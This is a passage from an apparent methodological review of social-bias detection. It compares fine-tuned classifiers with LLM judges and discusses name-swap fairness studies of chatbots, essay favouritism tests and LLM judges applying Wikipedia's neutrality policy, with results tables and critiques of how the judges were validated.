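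### What the labelled examples taught

Worked examples helped the LLMs mainly when the examples resembled the text being judged. Llama 70B had an F1 of 0.843 with five random examples, about the same as with none, and 0.885 with the five most similar training texts. GLM-4's exact-match score rose from 0.37 with no examples to 0.46 with random ones and 0.77 with similar ones.

The similar examples probably taught the models the benchmark's conventions. For example, the benchmark counts anti-Jewish bias as both racial and religious, but the policy in the prompt doesn't mention this. A zero-shot LLM that labelled such bias only as religious would therefore fail the exact-match test, even if it had interpreted the text correctly. A few similar labelled texts show the convention. However, this kind of few-shot judge needs the same labelled collection as a classifier, which removes one of the main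 attractions of using an LLM.

The exact-match score also seems to leave out unbiased texts. Llama 8B correctly left 31% of them unflagged, which alone would give it a score of about 0.08 over the full test set, but its reported score is 0.05. An auditor should therefore not take GLM-4's 0.78 as evidence that it is reliable on mostly harmless text.

Access to labels may explain more of the classifiers' lead than their design does. Majumdar and colleagues did not fine-tune the large LLMs, so their comparison can't separate the two. An older experiment, in *BEADS* (Raza, Rahman and Zhang, 2024), compared prompted and fine-tuned LLMs on bias labels that GPT-4 had proposed and experts had reviewed. With two examples in the prompt, the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored 61% and 53% accuracy. Fine-tuning raised them to 77% and 79%, which closed most of the gap with DistilBERT's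 85%.

### Where the classifiers' lead comes from

The classifiers' advantage is concentrated in a few sources. Here are the F1 scores for three of the models, with both LLMs using ten examples.

| Source | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 70B | DeBERTa-v2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, first part | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| WinoBias, second part | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Winogender | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
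| BBQ | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| BEC-Pro | 0.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| RedditBias | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| StereoSet | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| HateXplain | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| ToxiGen | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

On StereoSet, HateXplain and ToxiGen, Llama 70B and DeBERTa score within about a point of each other. DeBERTa's largest leads are on WinoBias, Winogender and BBQ, which contain many sentences that follow a pattern. In WinoBias, the label depends on whether the pronoun fits the stereotype of the job, so changing "she" to "he" in a sentence about a nurse in effect changes the label from biased to unbiased.

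A classifier can learn that rule from a few thousand examples, and an LLM that applies it inconsistently gets a low score. But an auditor probably wouldn't want the rule applied to single sentences in a newspaper, because many nurses in the news really are women. Counting such sentences over a whole collection could reveal a group disparity, for example if the newspaper never mentioned male nurses, but it would be odd to call each one biased wording.

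Classifiers could also label some texts correctly by recognising their source. Majumdar and colleagues say that the unbiased examples stop models from treating any mention of a group as bias. That holds for nine of the twelve sources, but the texts they took from CrowS-Pairs, ImplicitHate and SBIC are all biased. These three sources make up a fifth of the benchmark and almost 30% of its biased texts. A classifier that learned to recognise SBIC's style of joke could label every SBIC text correctly without assessing whether its content is biased. Removing near-duplicates doesn't prevent this, because texts with different meanings can share a style.

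Majumdar and colleagues' results support using a fine-tuned classifier when an auditor has thousands of labelled texts from the same kind of source as the texts to be audited. They did not train on eleven sources and test on the twelfth, which would be the obvious way to check whether a classifier works on a new source. They also did not test what an LLM could gain from reading a whole section, because few of the texts have any surrounding context.

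### Llama Guard 3 as a bias detector

Llama Guard 3 is a version of Llama that Meta fine-tuned to check messages to and from chatbots for harmful content. Its hate category might be usable for detecting bias, but published definitions of the category differ. The full description in Meta's *Llama Guard 3* guide covers hatred based on protected characteristics and content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes". Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue page for the same model, defines it more narrowly, as responses that demean or dehumanise people.

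The model's results fit the narrower definition better. It did well on HateXplain and had the best score of the four models reported for ToxiGen, but it caught none of the biased sentences in BEC-Pro and few of those in BBQ. The model accepts custom categories, and Majumdar and colleagues prompted it with their bias policy, which explicitly describes gender roles and occupations, but its safety training apparently influenced the results more than the policy did.

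They conclude that models of this kind are insufficient for detecting social bias, which is right if the aim is to find stereotypes. But Llama Guard had the highest J of the prompted models despite having the lowest F1. Its low F1 exaggerates how much worse it is than the others, because F1 rewards heavy flagging when most texts are biased, and Llama Guard flags sparingly. In a collection where 5% of texts are biased, about 15% of its flags would be correct, compared with 8% of Llama 70B's. An auditor who wanted only openly hateful passages could reasonably prefer it.

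### Errors that differ between kinds of bias

To check for unequal error rates, Majumdar and colleagues measured the miss rate for each axis and reported the gap between the highest and lowest. The gap was 19 percentage points for reweighted RoBERTa-large and 21 for DeBERTa-v2-XL. With ten examples in the prompt, it was 20 for Qwen 72B, 27 for Llama 70B, 35 for GLM-4 and 76 for Llama Guard. The classifiers did worst on bias based on nationality.

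Gaps of about 20 points are among the smallest in the study, but they are still large. If a classifier caught 95% of texts targeting religion and 76% of those targeting nationality, bias based on nationality would appear a fifth less common than bias based on religion, even if the two were equally common.

Reweighting cut the gap from 49 points to 19 for RoBERTa-base and from 31 points to 19 for RoBERTa-large. For RoBERTa-large, it also cut the overall miss rate from 10% to 3% but raised the false alarm rate from 22% to 33%, so J fell from 0.68 to 0.64. The reweighted version is safer for comparing axes, though the unweighted one is slightly better at preserving a gap between two groups on the same axis.

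Most fairness audits compare groups within an axis, such as women with men or Muslims with Christians. The study doesn't report error rates for individual groups and lists this as future work. An instrument could have equal error rates for religion and race and still miss twice as much bias against one religion as against another.

On texts that target two axes at once, such as a joke about black women, Llama 70B with worked examples did better than the classifiers, but not every prompted LLM did. For texts about both gender and race, reweighted RoBERTa-large's miss rate differed by up to 37 points from its rate for either axis alone, compared with 31 for DeBERTa-v2-XL and 9 for Llama 70B with ten examples. For gender and sexual orientation together, the differences were up to 44 points for RoBERTa-large, 28 for DeBERTa-v2-XL and 16 for Llama 70B, while GLM-4 and Llama Guard, also with ten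 examples, had differences of about 50 and 80. Part of the difficulty may come from how misses are counted. If a model has to name both axes to avoid a miss, one that names each axis 90% of the time, independently, will name both only 81% of the time. This doesn't explain why Llama 70B did so much better than the classifiers, which had seen relatively few texts with two targets.

### BiasGuard: reasoning from written rules

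BiasGuard, from Fan and colleagues, is an LLM trained to apply a rubric in fixed steps. It first identifies the group and what the sentence associates with it, then checks this against definitions of bias. Next it classifies the sentence as, for example, a direct claim, a report of someone else's view, sarcasm or a denial. Finally it applies seven rules, covering problems such as overgeneralisation and missing evidence, and gives a verdict with a confidence score.

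BiasGuard is built on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. In the first stage of training, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model generated up to four chains of reasoning for each text, which the researchers checked against the human label. BiasGuard learned to imitate this reasoning. In the second stage, BiasGuard generated eight answers for each text, and the researchers paired correct answers with incorrect ones. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the correct answer in each pair more probable relative to the incorrect one.

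The training texts came from ToxiGen and RedditBias. The tests used other texts from those two sources, as well as texts from three sources that BiasGuard hadn't trained on: Implicit Toxicity, SBIC and the Gab Hate Corpus. The table shows the percentage of texts that each instrument labelled correctly.

| Instrument | ToxiGen | RedditBias | Implicit Toxicity | SBIC | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
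| ToxiGen's own classifier | 90.3 | 53.5 | 41.3 | 55.6 | 60.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 34.6 | 58.4 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 53.9 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o with the rules | 68.4 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 80.8 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the rules | 63.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| BiasGuard | 73.2 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 74.0 | 71.3 |

The twelve-dataset benchmark could have missed how poorly a classifier can perform on sources it wasn't trained on. The ToxiGen classifier was easily the best instrument on its own source but scored between 41% and 60% on the other four. This is only one classifier, trained on one source of machine-written text, and a model trained on all twelve sources would probably do better.

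Most of the LLMs' improvement came from the written rules. They raised GPT-4o's average from 59% to 74%, and BiasGuard's average was 76%. But training let BiasGuard's 14-billion-parameter model match a much larger one. In a separate test of each step, the smaller model averaged 51% when asked only for a verdict, 64% with the rules, 67% after the first stage of training and 76% after the second. On SBIC, though, the untrained Llama 8B with the rules beat BiasGuard by 14 points, which is hard to explain if the training taught a general skill.

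Fan and colleagues say that LLM judges without rules do poorly mainly because they flag too many texts as biased. That explanation fits GPT-4o's results on SBIC, but on the other four sources the model missed more biased texts than it wrongly flagged unbiased ones. On Implicit Toxicity, adding the rules helped because the model caught more biased texts, while its false alarms hardly changed.

On Implicit Toxicity, OpenAI's moderation tool raised almost no false alarms but was right only 25.5% of the time, so at least 74% of the texts must be biased. Flagging every text would therefore score at least 74%, about the same as GPT-4o with the rules. BiasGuard's 81% is a real but modest improvement over flagging every text.

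### Newer models

The strongest prompted models in these two studies date from 2024. Evidence on newer models comes from related tasks and suggests that labelled training data still helps, though the gap can now be small. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) tested detection of anxiety in social media posts. Without any worked examples, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846 and GPT-5.6-luna scored 0.806. A fine-tuned BERT-base scored 0.824 and a BERT adapted to mental-health text scored 0.831, so only Claude Sonnet 5 beat the classifiers.

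The gap was wider on hate speech, where many tasks involve fine distinctions between categories. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, fine-tuned Alibaba's four-billion-parameter Qwen3 separately for each of their test datasets. It averaged 68.0 over 17 tasks, against 55.3 for a prompted GPT-5-mini. On HateXplain's labels, which separate hateful from merely offensive posts, Qwen3 scored 69.1 and GPT-5-mini 40.8. The distinction between hateful and offensive is largely a matter of convention, and Llama 70B had matched DeBERTa when the models only had to decide whether a HateXplain post was biased. GPT-5-mini scored 11 points higher than Qwen3 on one dataset's task of deciding simply whether a post was hateful.

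Edman and colleagues also trained a single model on 36 datasets together. It averaged 70.3, and they report that it generalised substantially better to unfamiliar datasets. This suggests that training a fine-tuned model on many datasets makes it less dependent on the peculiarities of any one. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) warns against the easier approach of giving a trained classifier a few extra examples from the new domain, which improved results there but badly damaged performance on the original task.

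*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. An LLM answers ten yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it targets a protected group, and a small decision tree trained on labelled data turns the answers into a verdict. Fully fine-tuned models did better on the data they had trained on, but the checklist held up better when the dataset changed. An auditor can also see which answers led to a flag.

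### Time and money

Majumdar and colleagues report median times per text of 13 milliseconds for RoBERTa-base, 36 for RoBERTa-large and about 100 for DeBERTa-v2-XL. The LLMs with eight or nine billion parameters took 305 to 385 milliseconds, and the two largest took 545 to 630. At those speeds, RoBERTa-base would take under four hours to process a million texts one at a time, and Llama 70B with ten examples would take nearly a week. The comparison is rough because the classifiers ran on a single local graphics card and the LLMs ran on a remote service, and either setup can process many texts in parallel. A judge that writes out its reasoning, as BiasGuard does, would normally take longer than one that returns only a label.

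Labeling can easily cost more than computing. BABE's trained raters cost about €2.70 per sentence. At that rate, labeling the roughly 24,800 texts that Majumdar and colleagues set aside for training would cost about €67,000. They avoided the expense by reusing existing datasets, which an auditor can also do if those datasets' definitions of bias suit the audit. A zero-shot judge needs labels only for a calibration set, while a classifier needs them for both training and calibration.

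An auditor can also use a classifier to decide which texts the LLM reads. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two models that reason from a written policy, describes this arrangement. The company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that may be relevant, and a slower reasoning model then reviews it. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some of its launches. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform the new models.

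With the error rates and times above, and 5% of texts biased, RoBERTa-base would pass about 36% of a million texts to Llama 70B, and the whole job would take about 63 hours instead of 164. Llama 70B would not process the biased texts that RoBERTa-base missed, so if RoBERTa-base misses more bias against some groups than others, that inequality carries over to the final result.

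## Unequal answers to different users: OpenAI's name study and the judging of long answers

Every instrument in the twelve-dataset benchmark classified individual texts as biased or unbiased. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) instead looked for group disparity between the answers that six of OpenAI's models gave to different users. First-person fairness is their term for fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to third parties such as job applicants whose CVs a model ranks.

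### One request, two names

ChatGPT sometimes knows a user's first name from the user's custom instructions or its Memory feature, which stores facts from earlier chats. At the time of the study, it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats. The researchers could therefore take a real request and generate answers to it as if different people had sent it. They used only the opening message of each chat, because a different first answer might have changed what the user typed next.

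For gender, the comparison had four steps:

1. The researchers generated answers to the same request for users with women's names, such as Ashley, and men's names, such as Anthony. They used the 15 most common names for each sex in US birth records since 1960.
2. They showed an LLM judge, GPT-4o, one answer from each group without revealing which was which. GPT-4o had to say whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the opposite would be, or whether neither would.
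3. They asked again with the answers in the opposite order and combined the results, because LLMs often favour an option for its position.
4. Over many requests, they took the rate of pairs that fitted a stereotype and subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed it.

The researchers had to hide the groups from GPT-4o. When they told it which answer belonged to which group, it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did so again after they swapped the group labels, contradicting its first judgment. Even a user's name inside an answer had this effect, so they replaced names with a placeholder.

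### Why one answer shows nothing

One request in the study was for the meaning of "RRSO". For a user called Stephanie, the chatbot explained that it is an operation to remove the ovaries and fallopian tubes. For Robert, it listed guesses such as "Regional Radiation Safety Officer". Stephanie's answer is helpful, Robert's is at worst unhelpful, and neither contains a biased word, so a reader would have to see both to suspect that the names made a difference.

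Even both answers together don't prove it, because a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time. Another request was about projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose users with women's names get education projects with probability p, and users with men's names with probability q. The chance that a random pair fits the stereotype is p(1 − q), and the chance that it reverses the stereotype is (1 − p)q. The net rate is

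p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

If both probabilities are 50%, a quarter of the pairs look sexist, another quarter look like the reverse, and the net rate is zero. If they are 60% and 40%, the rates are 36% and 16%, and the net rate of 20% equals the gap between the groups. Measuring that gap takes many pairs, and the gap can depend on trivial details of the request. When the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the ECE request, the mix of answers became the same for both names.

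Subtraction also cancels out the judge's false alarms when names have no effect on the answers, because a judge that isn't told the groups will make as many in one direction as in the other, on average. This removes the danger that unequal error rates pose when an audit compares flag rates. But a judge that misses half of the stereotypes in both directions would still halve the measured gap.

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) used a paired design without this protection. It compared answers to neutral questions with answers to versions that mention a disability, and an LLM judge scored each answer for quality. GPT-4o's answers scored at least 5% lower on 49% of the disability questions. But random variation alone would make some answers score lower, and the paper doesn't subtract the share that scored higher. It does report a significant drop in average score for one model, Llama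 3.1 8B.

The paired questions also differ in more than the user's identity. "How can parents support children's education at home?" is easier to answer than the same question about children with vision impairments, so a lower score could be due to the question being harder. A user's name, by contrast, shouldn't change the right answer to a question about RRSO. The judge's rank correlation with human quality ratings was 0.84, but the reported p-value of 0.001 implies that it was calculated from only about a dozen data points.

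### How often names made a difference

Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 11.4 million real requests by task. About 3.4 million fell into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, and the final analysis covered 1.1 million distinct requests. In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model.

Stereotype rates were higher for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, had a rate above 2% when asked to write a story, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, the judge flagged reversed stereotypes only about a tenth as often as stereotypes in the usual direction, so chance explains little of what it flagged. GPT-4o mini's rates were about twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from custom instructions. Across four models, rates were roughly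 3 to 12 times higher before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers.

GPT-4o also scored, one at a time, GPT-4o mini's answers in a random sample of chats for accuracy, clarity and seven other qualities. The scores did not differ significantly between women and men or between racial groups.

The low overall rate measures only the effect of a name. The method keeps the request fixed, so it can't detect worse answers to people who write in a dialect or in imperfect English. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this and cite other research in which GPT-4 answered less accurately for users with lower English proficiency.

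### Agreement with human raters

The researchers couldn't show private chats to outsiders, so they used public requests to check GPT-4o's judgments against people's. They chose about 50 pairs of answers for each comparison, and 40 people rated each pair. For gender, half the raters were women and half were men, and for race, half came from each of the two groups compared. A score of 1 means all the raters saw a harmful stereotype, and −1 means they all saw the reverse.

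The table shows how closely four LLM judges' ratings correlated with the average human rating.

| Names compared | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's and men's | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

GPT-4o's judgments matched people's well on gender but much less well on race. Most stereotype rates for race were lower than those for gender, but given the weaker agreement, this could be because the answers were fairer or because the judge was worse at recognising racial stereotypes. The Hispanic comparison had only 43 pairs, so its agreement of 0.34 has a wide uncertainty interval, from about 0.04 to 0.58. Llama's agreement of 0.69 on the same pairs suggests that a different judge might do better,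 but the sample is too small to be sure.

These correlations are also higher than they would be in a random sample, because the researchers deliberately picked examples from across the judge's whole range, including extreme cases found among more than 100,000 pairs. This is a sensible way to test a judge on rare events, but extreme cases are easier to agree about than the small differences in most pairs.

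It also means that people rated few of the ordinary pairs that GPT-4o judged harmless. The published rate is below 0.1%, so if people saw a net stereotype in even 0.5% of the pairs GPT-4o judged harmless, the true rate would be several times the published one.

### The bad-grammar request

In one of the largest disagreements between the judge and human raters, a user had asked the chatbot to "Use bad grammar three times in a single sentence." When the user was called Latasha, the chatbot answered "I ain't never seen nothin' like that before." When the user was called Julie, its answer began "I be goin' to the store later" and went on to say that the speaker "needs to gets" milk and bread. The judge scored the pair 0.95 for a harmful stereotype about Black people, while the human average was 0.00.

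A score of 0.95 means that GPT-4o was almost certain that Latasha's sentence was the stereotypically Black one. But "I be goin'" imitates African American English at least as closely as "ain't never" does, and many white Americans say "ain't never", so the pair arguably reverses the stereotype. The user had also asked for bad grammar, and both answers used it.

Swapping the order didn't prevent the error, if it was one. The score already combines both orders, so GPT-4o must have chosen the same interpretation each time. Swapping corrects for a judge's preference for one position, but not for a mistake it makes in both orders. GPT-4o also had to reply with a single letter, so auditors have no explanation to check.

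A human score of zero is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody saw a stereotype, or that equal numbers saw one in each direction. The difference would matter to an auditor, because a judge that confidently reports a stereotype is overconfident if people were evenly split, but is using a different definition of a stereotype if nobody saw one.

Another disagreement shows that a real effect of the name can be a poor measure of harm. When asked for a short biography of someone who loves books, the chatbot wrote about a woman for Kimberly and a man for James, and called the woman "a cherished friend to fellow book lovers". GPT-4o scored this 0.94, and people scored it 0.10. The name clearly affected the answer, and subtracting reverse stereotypes wouldn't remove such a case, but most people didn't find it harmful.

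Even when people agreed with GPT-4o, they gave less extreme scores. GPT-4o scored its three most extreme gender examples, including the RRSO pair, from 0.98 to 1.00, while people scored them from 0.62 to 0.78. The published rates are based on GPT-4o's scores, so the average person's ratings would probably have produced lower rates on the pairs it flagged.

The judge was even less reliable on style. When Eloundou and colleagues used it to look for consistent differences between the groups' answers, it judged GPT-4o mini's language to be simpler for women in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. But its simplicity ratings correlated with people's at only 0.48. GPT-4o rated one answer in a pair as simpler with complete confidence, but most people chose the other. The researchers present these findings as a proof of concept. With tens of thousands of pairs, a judge can establish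 a difference that is too small for any user to notice or that users would describe differently.

### Essays that argue for one group

Longer answers are harder to judge, because an essay can start fairly and end with a sweeping claim about a group. *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text* (Jeung, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) introduces LTF-TEST, an essay test with 11,948 prompts. Each prompt asks a leading question, such as "Why are women better leaders than men?", and has a counterpart with the groups swapped. The prompts cover 14 topics and ten kinds of group, including religion, age and body type.

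An LLM judge rates the introduction, the five reasons and the conclusion separately, and then gives the essay an overall score on a four-point scale:

| Score | What the essay does |
|---|---|
| −1 | Argues for the other group instead |
| 0 | Treats both groups evenly |
| 1 | Mildly favours the group named in the question |
| 2 | Strongly favours that group, with broad generalisations |

The difference between the average scores for a question and its counterpart measures favouritism. When asked why Black people were better than White people at something, an older model from Mistral wrote essays that averaged 0.56. When the groups were swapped, its essays averaged −0.28, so the model tended to argue against the question's premise. The gap of 0.84 points in favour of Black people is a group disparity, although many of the essays are also biased when judged individually.

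One of these two kinds of bias can fall while the other rises. Jeung and colleagues added the instruction "please do not rely on stereotypes" to the prompts. For GPT-3.5's essays about men and women, the share with an extreme score (2 or −1) fell from 72% to 30%, but the measured disparity between the sexes nearly doubled. Across the five models tested, the instruction generally reduced favourable claims about men more than those about women. An auditor who only counted biased essays would therefore judge the instruction a success and miss the increased disparity.

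The results also depend heavily on the questions. Averaged over the ten kinds of group, 67% of GPT-4o's essays got an extreme score, while the name study found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary requests. These findings are compatible because LTF-TEST asks a model to argue that one group is better, which most ordinary requests, such as those for help debugging code, don't do.

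### Training a smaller judge

To validate GPT-4o's ratings, two researchers independently scored 2,384 items and settled their disagreements by discussion. They agreed on 91.7% of the items before discussion, and GPT-4o matched the final labels on 93.3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the final labels are a consensus. Neither figure is corrected for chance.

Jeung and colleagues then fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on GPT-4o's ratings, so that other researchers could repeat the test without a commercial model. The small model matched 90.6% of the human labels, which means about 224 errors in 2,384 items, compared with about 160 for GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B, a similar model without this training, performed poorly as a judge in the name study, with a correlation of 0.26 for gender. The tasks are different, but the contrast suggests that much of the small model's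 accuracy came from fine-tuning.

A much smaller model can therefore be trained to imitate a judge, at least for one kind of text. Training took about 20 hours on graphics cards. This makes the two instruments harder to distinguish, because a small model trained on thousands of labelled examples is effectively a classifier, even if the labels came from an LLM that followed a rubric. But it can rate a whole essay, which is often too long for a DistilBERT with a 512-token limit.

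The small model also has a classifier's weaknesses. Its training data included GPT-4o's errors, so it probably learned some of them. It learned from essays with a fixed structure and a fixed set of questions, so its 90.6% accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate it would be on a newspaper column. Overall accuracy also doesn't show that it is equally strict with essays that praise women and essays that praise men.

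### Judging why a model gave its answer

A judge that can recognise a biased essay may still be unable to tell what caused another model's decision. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this on hate-speech detection in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. For the judge comparison, the detector was Alibaba's four-billion-parameter Qwen3, which decided whether each of 4,000 online comments mentioning Black or White people was toxic. They measured each decision's unfairness by swapping the racial terms and recording how much the detector's confidence in its label changed, which was about 2.5 percentage points on average.

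Two LLM judges, Qwen3 itself and OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, then assessed whether each decision relied on bias or stereotypes. In a variant of the task, they picked the five words that best explained each decision, and the researchers checked whether any was a racial term.

The alternative was an input-based explanation, which estimates how much each word influenced the decision, as SHAP and LIME do. This comparison used gradients, which measure how sharply the detector's output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. The researchers flagged the half of the decisions that the racial term influenced most.

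In the table, the last column gives the flagged decisions' share of all the unfairness measured, calculated from the published averages.

| Method | Decisions flagged | Average change, flagged | Average change, not flagged | Share of unfairness found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, direct verdict | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 | under 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct verdict | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 17% |
| Qwen3, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 | 72% |
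| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 | 70% |
| Gradient explanation | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 | 98% |

When asked for a direct verdict, Qwen3 flagged only 86 decisions, and those were fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better but missed most of the unfairness. The best comparison is among the methods that flagged about half of the decisions, and the gradient explanation clearly did best of these. Its lead was smaller within each combination of racial group and predicted label, where its flags correlated with unfairness at 0.19, compared with about 0.10 for the best judge result.

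The judges had a harder task because they were given only the comment and the label, while the gradient explanation uses the detector's internal calculations. A comment about Black people that the detector labels toxic may be toxic for reasons unrelated to race, and the text doesn't show how the detector would have labeled it if "Black" were replaced with "White". A judge given one chatbot answer has the same problem, because the answer doesn't show what another user would have received.

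Auditors who can run the model themselves don't need a judge or an explanation for this, because they can swap the words and measure the change directly. Wang and colleagues found that direct measurement was also better for choosing the fairest of several models. Explanations could identify unfair decisions within one model, but they weren't reliable for comparing models, possibly because training a model to be fairer also changes its explanations. Gradient-based explanations also require access to a model's internals, which outside auditors of commercial chatbots rarely have.

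### Several answers for each persona

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) applies the paired method to newer models. Its benchmark, CAB, contains about 400 questions in which users mention their sex, race or religion in passing. The researchers had an LLM write and repeatedly revise the questions to make biased answers more likely, then removed unsuitable ones by hand. In one question, a company founder asks for an email proposing how to split the shares with two partners. xAI's Grok 4 proposed that a male founder take 40% and have the final say on key matters, but it proposed an equal split and collaboration for a female founder.

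The judge, GPT-5 mini, receives three answers for each persona at once, which makes it less likely to mistake a random difference for a systematic one. It rates how strong the bias is, whether the question justified different answers, whether the model openly discussed the bias, and whether it refused to answer one group. The benchmark's main score is high only if the bias is strong, unjustified and unacknowledged. The score therefore separates answers that discuss a stereotype from answers that apply one, which the stereotype classifiers couldn't do.

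All nine models tested gave some biased answers, and more than 65% of the questions about sex drew a biased answer from at least one model. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest bias scores. The questions were selected to elicit bias, so these figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's rate for random chats. When the researchers replaced the explicit mention of a group with a name typical of that group, scores fell by about 40%. A study that varies only names may therefore underestimate how differently a chatbot treats users who state their sex or race.

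For the human check, the researchers recruited 75 people online. Each survey included a pair of identical summaries, and 26 people failed to rate them as showing no difference. The researchers removed those 26 and two others who gave nearly constant scores, leaving 47. Some of the 26 may just have been careless, but untrained raters can evidently see differences that aren't there, as GPT-4o did when it knew the groups.

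Human ratings rose with the judge's, but over a narrower range. People gave higher scores than the judge to the answers it rated fair, and lower scores to those it rated most biased. Similarly, in the name study, people gave less extreme ratings than GPT-4o to the examples it rated most extreme.

The narrower range could have causes other than exaggeration by the judge. The researchers selected items by the judge's score, and when one noisy measurement is extreme, a second is usually less so. Because the full answers often ran to a page, people rated short summaries instead. An LLM wrote the summaries, with instructions to bring out factual differences between the personas. This probably made some differences easier to notice, but the researchers found that the summaries lost nuances of style and phrasing.

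When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers to the questions about sex again, its scores were close to GPT-5 mini's and slightly higher on average. So the result doesn't depend on one company's judge, though two LLMs can make the same mistakes. The human ratings support using the judge to rank models or to find the topics where bias is worst, but they give less support to drawing conclusions from the size of a gap. On the questions about sex, average bias scores ran from 1.41 for GPT-5 to 1.95 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on a five-point scale. Human raters, who used a narrower range of scores, would probably have put the two models closer together.

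## Neutrality as a written rule: Wikipedia edits and political chatbot answers

Anyone can read the definition of bias given to an LLM judge, but the judge may not apply it as the people who wrote it would. Wikipedia offers a good test because its Neutral Point of View policy is public and its editors have left a long record of applying it. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, gave the policy to three LLMs and found that their verdicts matched the editors' decisions only slightly more often than chance. Anthropic and OpenAI have written their own neutrality rules for chatbots' political answers and also use LLMs to apply them.

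### Giving a model Wikipedia's policy

Under the policy, editors should not state opinions as facts, facts as opinions, or seriously contested claims as facts. They should also use nonjudgmental language and indicate how prominent each opposing view is. Checking prominence requires outside sources, so Ashkinaze and colleagues used sentences whose wording was the problem.

The sentences came from Wikipedia edits made between 2004 and 2019. In each edit, an editor changed a sentence because it broke the neutrality policy. The original sentence counts as biased and the new version as neutral. The models saw one sentence at a time, without the article. Half of the sentences were biased, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

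The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Mistral's Mistral-Medium, all now several generations old. They gave each model three prompts: a bare request to classify the sentence, the policy itself, and a version of the policy narrowed to biased wording. They tried each prompt with and without ten labelled examples from the same topic, and ran every combination on 300 sentences.

Average accuracy was 58%. GPT-4 with the policy and no examples did best, at 63%, but the choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference for any model. The researchers then had GPT-4 reason step by step, with 20 examples that included reasons for the verdicts. This produced the study's headline figure of 64%, but the test had only 90 sentences, so one percentage point is about one sentence. A prompt that GPT-4 wrote and refined for itself reached 61%.

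Wikipedia's definition therefore added almost nothing to what the models had already learned about the meaning of "biased". BiasGuard's written rules had a much larger effect on GPT-4o, probably because they address particular mistakes, such as flagging a sentence that rejects a stereotype. Wikipedia's policy states general principles, which editors interpret case by case.

GPT-3.5 and Mistral-Medium also made opposite errors. Without examples, GPT-3.5 labeled 83% of the sentences biased. Given its accuracy of about 54%, this implies that it flagged roughly 87% of the biased sentences and 79% of the neutral ones. With examples, it flagged about 65% and 53%, so the examples made it flag fewer sentences but hardly improved its ability to distinguish the two kinds. Mistral-Medium more often erred by labeling biased sentences neutral, although every prompt defined even a slight violation as bias.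 GPT-4's errors were evenly balanced.

Across all models and prompts, accuracy was 63% on biased sentences and 53% on neutral ones. Youden's J is therefore 0.16, so a true gap of 10 percentage points in the share of biased sentences between two groups of articles would appear as less than 2 points.

### One editor's decision as the right answer

The easiest biased sentences contained an obvious sign of bias, such as praise for a novel's "brilliant" demonstration of an idea. Among the hardest was one saying that on a clear day "they" can see far over the plains of Illinois and across Lake Michigan. An editor changed it on grounds of neutrality, but it is hard to tell why from the sentence alone.

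Strong words also caused false alarms when the writer was reporting someone else's opinion. The models flagged a sentence about an advertisement that called Barack Obama a hypocrite, and Mistral-Medium flagged one about Iran's rulers denouncing the necktie as decadent. The narrowed policy tells writers to attribute opinions to the people who hold them, and both sentences do so. The stereotype classifiers made a similar mistake with "Not all Muslims are violent", but the models here had been given a relevant rule.

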